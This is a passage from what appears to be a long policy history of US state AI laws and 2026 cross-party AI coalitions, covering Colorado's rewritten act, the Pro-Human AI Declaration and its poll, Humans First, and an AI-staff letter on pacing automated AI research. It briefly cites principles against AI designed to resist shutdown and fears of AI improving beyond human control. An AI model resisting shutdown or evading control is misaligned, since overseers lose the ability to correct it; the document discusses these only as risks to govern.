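| Virginia bill, 2025 | It is "specifically intended to autonomously" make such a decision or be a substantial factor in one | Vetoed |
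| Colorado act, 2026 | Its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result | Signed, with duties from January 2027 |

Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to rank them and interviews the top ten. On a plain reading, Connecticut's bills and Colorado's 2024 law cover this, because the ranking decides who gets an interview. Virginia's bill probably doesn't, since nobody built the chatbot specifically to choose employees. But Virginia's list of consequential decisions included parole and Colorado's did not, so a score that leads to someone being denied parole would count in Virginia but probably not in Colorado.

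Colorado's 2026 act is hard to apply to the recruiter. Its definition mentions ranking, but the act exempts tools that talk to consumers in ordinary language if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid it. The chatbot's maker may meet both conditions while the recruiter ignores them, and a court would then have to decide whose intention matters.

### Colorado legislates first

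Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI Act on 17 May 2024. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, to run risk-management programmes, to assess their systems' impact, to notify people and to let them appeal. Polis worried that it would create "a complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

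The discussions began after the law had passed. Rodriguez chaired a task force of lawmakers, officials, businesses and consumer advocates. Chamber of Progress (2025) told the task force that the definitions were deeply flawed, that nobody could define AI without regulating most consumer software, and that the state should at least delay the law. Consumer and labour groups asked the task force to remove loopholes and cover more companies.

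The task force's February 2025 report listed a few points on which agreement looked possible, including the scope of "consequential decision". The sides remained firmly opposed on whether companies should owe a duty of care at all, how many small firms to exempt, and whether a company should get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general sued. Shared definitions would not have settled these disputes, which were about who should bear the cost of preventing discrimination.

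That spring, Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the law and then withdrew it. He tried again in a special session in August, but negotiations broke down over liability. Consumer advocates wanted developers to share responsibility with the companies that use their software, and technology firms refused. Lawmakers settled for moving the start date to 30 June 2026.

Polis then convened his own working group, which proposed replacing most of the preventive duties with notices, explanations and human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* calls the proposal a near-total rewrite. The law firm thought it friendlier to business and wondered whether it could pass.

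Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department, which Trump had told to contest state AI laws, joined the suit on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed with xAI to hold off on enforcing the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce it. Four days later the sponsors introduced Senate Bill 26-189, which reflected the working group's proposals, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page.

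The new act no longer requires companies to take reasonable care against discrimination or to assess their systems' impact. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the full text, requires these things instead:

- Developers must tell the companies that use their tools what the tools are for, what kinds of data trained them and where they fail.
- Companies must warn people before using such a tool for a consequential decision.
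- After a refusal or a worse deal, they must explain the tool's role within 30 days.
- People can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the output. This standard is more precise than the European AI Act's requirement of "effective" oversight, though the commercial exception weakens it.

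Industry won several other points. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible. The act excludes advertising, classroom personalisation (one of Abbate's concerns) and routine scheduling, unless the scheduling affects things like pay or access to a job. That may disappoint unions worried about scheduling software. Alston & Bird notes that the exemption for small businesses has gone, which is a win for the consumer side. The act also addresses liability, the issue that had ended the talks in August. It divides fault between developers and the companies using their tools in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, but gives individuals no new right to sue.

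Polis's office credited "extensive, thoughtful discussion", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Two years of discussion produced the proposals, but there was no vote until a court blocked the old law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) stresses that lawmakers repealed significant parts of the act and delayed it again. Nobody in Colorado has yet received a notice because of either law.

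Most of what survived in Colorado's AI law matches two beliefs in the 2024 open letter, that people should know when AI is being used to judge them and that a human should be able to step in. The duty to prevent discrimination, which the letter hadn't listed as a shared belief, was dropped. This is only one state, and the lawsuit strongly influenced the outcome, but the letter was a fair guide to what both parties would vote for.

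### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia's legislature narrowly passed Maldonado's bill in February 2025. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called it "full of loopholes, loose definitions, and more". Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March, arguing that its rigid framework would burden small firms and that existing laws already prohibited discrimination. The narrower definition had lost the bill some supporters without winning over the governor. Unlike Newsom after his veto in California, Youngkin didn't ask for a second bill.

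In Connecticut, the opposition came from another Democrat, Governor Ned Lamont, who feared that a strict law would drive companies away. In both 2024 and 2025, the Senate passed Maroney's bill but the House let it die without a vote. In 2026 Lamont helped write the bill, along with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong, according to the Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) reported that it passed 131 to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate. Lamont signed it in late May.

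The law covers children's use of social media, among other subjects. It also requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when they use AI tools in employment decisions, if the tools are deployed in October 2027 or later. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers who advise companies, point out that the employment rules require no risk assessments and do not address "algorithmic discrimination". Maroney told Pluribus News in 2024 that he was particularly concerned about discrimination by AI systems.

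The two states offer a rough comparison. Colorado legislated first while Connecticut kept negotiating, and both passed disclosure laws within weeks of each other. But Colorado's covers loans, housing, insurance and health care as well as jobs, and it lets people ask for human review. Having a law already in place may have forced companies to negotiate about those subjects. Connecticut avoided the two postponements and the federal lawsuit that Colorado faced. It has also begun to review its laws after passing them. In September 2026, a new working group from industry, universities and government agreed to sort existing measures into ones to start, stop or continue, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

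### Do shared definitions spread mistakes?

Critics of the multistate group say that coordination lets states copy untested definitions. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that Colorado's ambiguous terms spread to states as conservative as Texas and South Carolina while Colorado was trying to scale them back. As an example of overreach, Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* describes a plumber who might have to write an impact assessment before using a language model to draft invoices, because an invoice affects the terms on which a customer gets a service.

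Colorado's lawmakers seem to have taken this kind of criticism seriously. The 2026 act excludes low-stakes business processes and tools used only to draft or organise information. Texas also changed course. Tech Policy Press' *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy* traces Capriglione's first bill to the multistate group and describes resistance from his own party. He replaced it with a much narrower bill, which became law in June 2025. The definitions reached bills in several states, but governors and legislators stopped most of those bills.

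The policy analyst Dean Ball made a different complaint in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He objected that more than a dozen state bills resembled the European law yet varied considerably from one another. If he is right, the group spread an idea without achieving the uniform wording that was supposed to make it bearable for companies.

Maroney answers that the states were going to legislate anyway. Companies complained about a patchwork of state laws, so lawmakers tried to agree on concepts early, and each state could still adapt its own bill. This is a good reply to a company that wants uniform rules, but a weaker one to the charge that the definitions were untested, because agreement among legislators doesn't show how a definition works in a bank or a hospital. The critics don't have that evidence either, since Colorado's duties never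 applied to anyone.

### Nine Democrats and the RAISE Act

By early 2026 the most active coordination had moved to a private group on the messaging app Signal. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's Assembly, founded the group, "Frontier AI Legislators", in 2025. It has nine members from seven states and no Republicans, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. Several members, including Bores, Monique Priestley of Vermont and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, had signed the 2024 open letter.

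The lawmakers share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said that lobbyists were "going state by state, and sometimes saying different things to different people". He accepts that states should sometimes differ, but wants the differences to be intentional. Priestley had found the work isolating, because often only one or two people in a legislature lead on AI, and they face some of the world's biggest companies.

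The group influenced New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Earlier versions had also required outside audits. Bores and his co-sponsor came to see that section as "weakened" and removed it, planning to address audits in a separate bill. They did so partly because colleagues in the group chat warned that a weak audit rule in New York would become the ceiling elsewhere, since lobbyists in other states could point to it and ask why anyone needed more.

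R Street's critics fear that other states will copy a strict rule, while Bores's fellow legislators fear that they will copy a weak one. The legislators' fear has some support, since New York's final law follows California's in many places. But the decision means that unless New York passes the separate bill, the RAISE Act leaves its largest AI developers without even a weak duty to let outsiders check their work.

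## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

By early 2026, the most active group coordinating state AI bills was a private chat among nine Democrats. The Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 pause letter, instead looked for principles that almost anyone outside the AI companies could accept. It published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. The declaration's endorsers included Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser.

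In terms of the five depths, these people had agreed on principles and the outlines of a few policies, but not on a bill. Within weeks, one of the organisations behind the declaration split along party lines.

### The meeting in New Orleans

In early January 2026, about 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included church leaders, union representatives, progressives who had campaigned for Bernie Sanders to run for president, and Trump-supporting commentators. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them. They met under the Chatham House Rule, as the state lawmakers had, and the list of attendees is still private.

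The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. It had invited people from the industry to its 2017 meeting at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The 2017 meeting produced 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, told Nguyen that it left companies out this time deliberately, because she had seen their size and money eventually make their view dominant at other events.

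The people in New Orleans mostly ratified a text that others had already drafted. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the declaration at several in-person workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting. There had also been a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't travel to New Orleans. So some signatories helped write the text, whereas hardly any signatories of the pause letter had done so. The institute still chose the guests and ran the drafting, the latter according to Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*, which draws on CNBC's coverage.

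Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Nguyen he was surprised how quickly everyone in New Orleans agreed. But he told CNBC that the consensus was painstaking and came from people who had thought about AI's dangers for years. Both accounts could be true if the drafters had done the slow work of reaching agreement at the workshops.

Nguyen reports that 94 percent of the roughly 90 attendees approved even the least popular principle, which means about five withheld their approval. She doesn't name the principle, and nobody she quotes explains how proposals reached the final list or why the drafters dropped others. If the drafters had already removed the contentious proposals, the 94 percent mostly measures how well they predicted objections.

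A principle on autonomous weapons may be among the things the drafters removed. Allen gave Nguyen three examples of quick agreement: AI alone shouldn't run lethal autonomous weapons, companies shouldn't profit from children's emotional attachment, and AI shouldn't become a legal person. The declaration has principles on the last two but none on autonomous weapons, and the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction. The drafters may have thought that their general principles on human control covered the subject, or they may have feared losing signatures. The omission became conspicuous in late February because Anthropic was fighting with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

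Weingarten told Nguyen why a teachers' union would take part. She said her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but lawmakers would be nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives acted together. "And you start with a statement of principles," she added.

### Thirty-three principles

Dawn reported that the declaration has 34 principles, but its own page lists 33, under five headings:

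1. Keeping humans in charge (seven principles). Powerful systems need an off-switch, companies must be honest about what their systems can do, and nobody should develop superintelligence until certain conditions hold.
2. Avoiding concentration of power (six). There should be no AI monopolies and no bailouts for AI companies, and major changes to work and society need democratic support.
3. Protecting the human experience (seven). Most of these concern children, addictive chatbots, and AI that people could mistake for a human.
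4. Human agency and liberty (six). These cover privacy, free speech, religious practice and legal personhood.
5. Responsibility and accountability for AI companies (seven). These cover liability, independent safety standards, and duties of care when AI does the work of a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

The principles vary greatly in how much they commit anyone to. Here are seven, from the vaguest to the most precise:

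| Principle | What signatories accept | Depth of agreement | What a bill would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humanity must stay in control and choose what to delegate | A shared concern, phrased as a principle | Nearly everything |
| Shared prosperity | Many people should benefit from the wealth AI creates | Shared principle | Whether to use taxes, wages, public ownership or something else |
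| Independent oversight | Outsiders must review highly autonomous systems before development and be able to forbid them | Shared principle, with the outline of a policy | Which systems, which body, which test |
| Chatbot testing | Chatbots need testing before release, as drugs do, for effects such as suicidal thoughts | Shared policy | Who tests, and which result blocks a release |
| Labelling | Clear labels on AI content that people might take for human work | Shared policy | Who attaches the label, and the penalty for leaving it off |
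| Executive liability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, or for catastrophic harm | Shared policy, close to legal text | Which systems are prohibited, and what the executive must have known |
| No AI personhood | The law must not treat AI as a person | Closest to legal text | Little, for this half of the principle |

A legislature could adopt the ban on legal personhood almost as it stands, and Utah passed a similar rule in 2024. The ban is also a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. A pastor may believe that only God creates persons. A consumer lawyer may worry that a company would blame its software to escape a lawsuit, and an AI safety researcher may fear a system with a legal right not to be switched off. All three could vote for the ban without discussing their reasons.

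But signatories also agree, in the second half of the principle, that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". To enforce that, a court would need to know what makes something deserve personhood, a question that the first half lets everybody avoid.

Another principle requires AI to be "trustworthy", meaning transparent, accountable, reliable and free from perverse private or authoritarian interests. The American signatories defined the word in one sentence, while the European Union's experts spent ten months writing seven requirements for it.

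### What the signatories left out

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, which was central to the laws in Colorado and the European Union. The principles on liability and transparency could help someone harmed by a biased system, but the declaration doesn't identify bias as a harm. Many conservatives regard talk of "equity" as partisan, so a principle about it might have driven away some of the drafters' allies. The declaration's supporters value its breadth, but it leaves out much of the near-term side of the 2023 dispute.

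The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, signed but added a statement, which appears on the declaration's page. The institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and argued that work is essential to human dignity and must be central to any AI policy. It listed eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining rights, copyright protection, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and civil rights for workers. None of the 33 principles deals directly with collective bargaining or copyright, although the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed. The institute also warned its new allies not to accept that AI adoption is inevitable.

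The Future of Life Institute initially announced that the AFL-CIO had signed, but later corrected this because the Tech Institute is a separate entity.

The Project Liberty Institute, part of a network that wants people to control their own data, also had a reservation. It strongly backed the declaration but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration". This seems true of liability. One principle makes developers legally liable for inadequate safety controls, but Fathom, another signatory, had campaigned for the California bill that would have given certified AI developers a defence in some lawsuits. Fathom could argue that certification is how a developer proves its controls were adequate, while a parent whose child had died might see that defence as the kind of shield the declaration opposes.

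The declaration also does not address preemption of state laws, which later divided campaigners. Encode AI signed the declaration, and Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it personally. In July, Encode welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step in the right direction, while Bullock's organisation objected to the way it overrode state laws, and both positions are consistent with all 33 principles.

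The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, signed the declaration, whose 33 principles include several about children. In September it also signed the letter to the Senate that left chatbot rules for children out of its minimum demands. A short list of demands can't include every group's priority the way a long list of principles can.

### The superintelligence clause

The most radical principle, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, predates the meeting. The Future of Life Institute called for it in a separate statement in October 2025. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so. Hardin's release links to the announcement of the statement, whose first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, Rice, the conservative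 broadcaster Glenn Beck, the businessman Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates. Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Beck and Branson later endorsed the declaration, so a politically mixed group had already accepted this demand before the New Orleans meeting.

The declaration keeps the October statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, and both its conditions, almost unchanged. In October the prohibition was the whole statement, so nobody could sign without supporting it. In March it was one of 33 principles, between a general one on human control and one about off-switches, so a church or a parents' group might accept it as part of the package without planning to campaign for it. The October statement also defined superintelligence, but the declaration doesn't.

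Neither text explains who would certify a scientific consensus, whether scientists who work for AI companies would count, or whether "public buy-in" means a referendum, a vote in Congress or an opinion poll. The declaration's principle against designing AI that can improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown has no such conditions. If a legislature adopted this principle, it might bind companies sooner than the prohibition on superintelligence would.

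Mustafa Suleyman's signature suggests that people with different views on superintelligence can accept the clause. He runs AI work at Microsoft, and the declaration's page now lists him among the four most prominent signatories. In November 2025 he had announced a team there to work on what he called "humanist" superintelligence, designed to stay under human control. He may see no contradiction, since the clause sets conditions for superintelligence and doesn't rule it out forever, though a campaigner who wants a permanent ban can also sign it.

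### The poll

The Future of Life Institute published a poll along with the declaration. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that the poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute paid for the poll and worked on it with a firm called Tavern Research. Javorsky told Nguyen that a room full of activists might wrongly believe they were representative, and that they had to check their principles with "real people".

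Respondents first chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, Statement A described AI that serves people and doesn't replace them, with humans in charge, no concentration of power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, and accountable companies. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose A and 10 percent chose B. Seventy-three percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 chose A, as did 89 percent of Harris voters.

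Respondents also rated individual principles. These are some of the results:

| Question | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% | Not published |
| Executives should face criminal penalties for prohibited child-targeted systems or catastrophic harm | 77% | Not published |
| Protect children and families from AI designed to create attachment, or allow it as tutor, coach or companion without strict limits | 73% | 15% |
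| Prevent AI monopolies, or accept that concentration is natural | 69% | 16% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until the two conditions hold | 69% | 9% |

"Not published" refers to the institute's summary, which links to fuller results.

The sample was reasonable. The pollsters weighted it by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, including questions about politicians who don't exist. This weighting made the survey less precise. Its reported margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,004 people, so it is about as precise as a random sample of 435. That hardly matters when the gaps are more than 50 points.

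The questions are a bigger problem. Statement A contains at least six attractive ideas, and someone who cared only about privacy would have had to choose it. Statement B contains nothing a voter might want from faster AI, such as cheaper medicine or an advantage over China. The individual principles also leave out trade-offs, and for most of them people only had to say whether they agreed with something that sounds sensible. Rating statements one at a time tends to inflate agreement. An AI industry sponsor could probably have written a pair of statements that produced the opposite result.

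The poll is better evidence about the two parties. Trump voters and Harris voters saw the same wording, and neither group had a majority in favor of fast development with few rules on any issue. That helps a Republican legislator who wonders whether his voters would punish him for regulating AI. But it doesn't show how much voters care, or whether they would still support a principle once somebody turned it into a bill.

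The survey also came too late to influence the text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on the petition site Ekō, dates the institute's copy of the declaration to 28 January, three weeks before the survey. The institute's reports of the results differ slightly. Hardin gives 83 percent support for the most popular principle, while the institute's page on the poll gives the 85 percent shown above.

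### Signatories, a petition and a coalition

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch. According to its page, 313 organisations and 908 individuals now do. The organisation count needs some caution because several names appear twice in the published list. The list also ranges from large bodies like the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and Common Cause to a travel website, a photography business and a research network on extraterrestrial intelligence.

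Some people signed without attending anything. A rabbi who wrote about the declaration in Sinai and Synapses' *A Pro-Human Declaration* had planned to attend one of the institute's conferences but missed it because of a blizzard. The rabbi signed because he or she thought people can debate the details of policy but most would agree that AI should serve humanity. That is a sound reason to sign a statement of principles, and it also explains why the signatures don't predict much about the signers' views on policy details.

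The campaign group Ekō then set out to collect a million signatures from the public and deliver them to policymakers and company executives. Its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, has people state their support for the declaration and then shows only its five headings. The principle on superintelligence is in a linked document. The petition opens with an attack on "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", who don't appear in the declaration.

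The institute began an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity, it couldn't endorse candidates in the midterm elections.

The next organised step was the Pro-Human AI Coalition, announced on 15 September 2026 in Project Liberty's press release *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). On its website, the coalition describes five kinds of work: coordinating policy at state, federal and international level; designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair; helping countries other than the United States and China to cooperate; testing campaign messages; and creating demand for better products.

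The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute, which wanted more detail on liability and competition. As chief executive, he was in a good position to ask for it. But the coalition's leadership is a much narrower group than the one in New Orleans. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic funder), Ergo Impact and Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded. No union, church or parents' group has a seat. The committee's members may be better at drafting policy, but they can't promise that the teachers or the evangelicals will support the result.

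The declaration doesn't endorse any bill. Its clause on superintelligence has the same aim as the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed, and its principles on labelling and liability resemble many state proposals. Campaigners had asked for all of these measures before the declaration, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it influenced anyone.

### Humans First, left and right

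Humans First, another signatory, tried to turn the same idea into a mass movement. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, incorporated it in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* and The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, also gave Humans First a loan to be repaid from donations.

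Humans First called itself nonpartisan and had separate wings for the left and the right. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, led the right wing. Allen also joined. He had told people at the New Orleans meeting that they could inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one.

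The group held nine town halls in early March, starting in Florida. There it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which among other things would have required a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. The state senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote.

Close to 75 people then met at St Michael's Church in Manhattan, among them engineers from AI companies and neighbours worried about electricity prices, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors. Spitfire News reported that they listed 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. Its reporter, who attended, thought the audience leaned liberal.

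The Spitfire reporter described a conflict between protecting children and protecting privacy that the two wings had not faced together. Almost everyone in the room raised a hand when an organiser asked who was worried about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First was backing the Florida bill, and checking the age of chatbot users would probably require adults to upload identity documents too. The declaration has separate principles on protecting children and personal data, and its signatories never had to choose between them. The reporter also warned progressives that Republican officials would enforce most of the laws progressives were helping to pass, and that Democrats would have little say in how.

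### The attack from the White House

Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay about Humans First on X. The post got more than 21 million views. Musk reposted it and called the essay "troubling".

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, wrote the essay. He argued that Humans First was a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that has funded much of AI safety. He wrote that its donors were mostly progressives in California who needed conservative faces to sell regulation to Republicans. He pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received over $12 million from a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that the group's website didn't mention the people who had incorporated it. He thought the real purpose was censorship,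 a claim Sacks repeated. Schachtel also called the meetings behind the declaration "carefully engineered", though he conceded that Bannon and Beck might believe what they had signed.

Much of the factual part holds up. An organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, confirmed to NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money. The censorship charge is much weaker. The declaration, which Schachtel treats as part of the same scheme, forbids AI from curtailing free speech, and Humans First's demand in New York was about campaign donations. Allen told NBC News that nobody had tricked him and that he had worked on the subject for years. The Center for AI Safety replied that effective altruism should have less influence on AI safety, not more.

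### Why the group became conservative

About a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives, with Kremer as its chair. Its progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization", according to the announcement, which The Dossier quoted. The group now described its members as "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an America First AI policy. A few days earlier, Kremer (2026) had written in the *Washington Times* as if this were a conservative project, praising the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and urging Trump's supporters to take on the AI billionaires.

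People explained the change in different ways:

- Kremer told Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that a joint group was a great idea in theory but couldn't work in practice. "I mean, our lexicon is different," she said, and so was the way each side operated.
- Schachtel thought that the founders were keeping the same donors and the same agenda, and had simply made one package for each side.
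- The *Washington Examiner* suggested a tactical motive. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so a conservative group had a better chance of being heard.

The attack may also have contributed to Humans First's decision to drop the left, though nobody there gave it as a reason. Sacks and Musk had told millions of conservatives that the group was a left-wing trap, and breaking with the left was an obvious way to answer them.

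That answer didn't work, and in July Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeated the charge, drawing on Fox News Digital. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, in the Daily Wire, reported that Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, had noticed that the group's website used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. The platform may well have been left over from the months when half of the group's leadership was progressive. Berrien also treated the group's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its America First position, but the label came earlier.

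The next thing Humans First did is probably the best evidence about who controlled it. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that in May the group organised a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. AI safety groups want this, and Schachtel's theory explains it well. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed the letter.

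The theory explains later events less well. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that Humans First had called a national day of protest against data centres for 18 July, with rallies planned in at least 13 places. Data centres worry neighbours and environmentalists much more than people who fear a loss of control. In October the group published a platform that combined export controls with visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026). Export controls are popular in AI safety, but a progressive donor is unlikely to have asked for visa restrictions, so by then the group seems to have had its own agenda.

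Kremer's explanation fits this better, and it bears most directly on seeking agreement first because it is about language. The two wings had shared a statement of principles and a list of companies to oppose, and had appeared on stage together. According to her, they still couldn't use the same language with their own supporters. An America First case for testing AI appeals to national strength and distrust of elites, while a progressive case appeals to public control and fairness. An agreement that leaves out the reasons may survive among scholars or negotiators, who mostly talk to each other, but it is harder to sustain in a movement, which has to give its members reasons every day.

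### What conservatives agreed on alone

The May letter, signed by a narrower group, goes further than the declaration. The declaration calls for independent review of systems that are "highly autonomous" and hard to control. The letter asks the government to test, vet and approve potentially dangerous models before companies deploy them, and compares this with the controls on nuclear material and aircraft. It doesn't define "potentially dangerous", but it specifies the form of oversight and who would carry it out. Three of its signatories, Bannon, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, had also endorsed the declaration.

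Rawls's test for an overlapping consensus is whether a group would still support the shared principles after it became dominant. Republicans were dominant in 2026 and the White House wanted light regulation, but these signatories still pressed Trump, who was on their own side, for rules. That is a modest point in the declaration's favour, though it doesn't apply to the administration, which had never accepted the principles.

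Trump eventually signed a weaker AI oversight order than they had wanted, and Kremer claimed it as a victory, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which relays *Washington Post* reporting.

Some cooperation across party lines continued without central direction. A chapter of the Illinois Green Party helped run one of the July protests near Chicago, and Alexandria Keating-Sofiakis, a congressional candidate affiliated with the party, organised another. She called data centres a "cross-partisan problem". Townhall presented the Greens' involvement as proof that the conservative label was a lie. It may only mean that Greens and Trump supporters who live near a planned data centre both want to stop it, which doesn't require a shared vocabulary or agreement on 33 principles. Several of the rallies drew small crowds.

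## AI company staff, AI companies and the 2026 calls for a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute kept AI companies out of the New Orleans meeting that approved the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Less than five months after the declaration appeared, people who work at those companies released their own public request, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

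The signers were worried about the automation of AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to achieving it, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on. The signers therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow everyone at once if they ever need to, but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

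The signers didn't describe the tools, but one would have to let a government check that a rival is keeping its side of a deal. In his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The research found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the company reports enough about them, so an inspector could in principle rerun a sample and catch a false report. Another tool would have to be a legal one, because Geoff Penington, a signer at OpenAI, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems.

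Many signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Two signers had taken part in the arguments over state laws. Dean Ball, who had criticised state AI bills for resembling the European law, now worked at OpenAI, and Dawn Song, who had contributed to California's expert report, was at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

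The signers were still a small minority of the staff. Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Trask took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

### What the signers agreed on

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode had co-sponsored both California bills and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it was working both with company staff and with a coalition that had excluded the companies.

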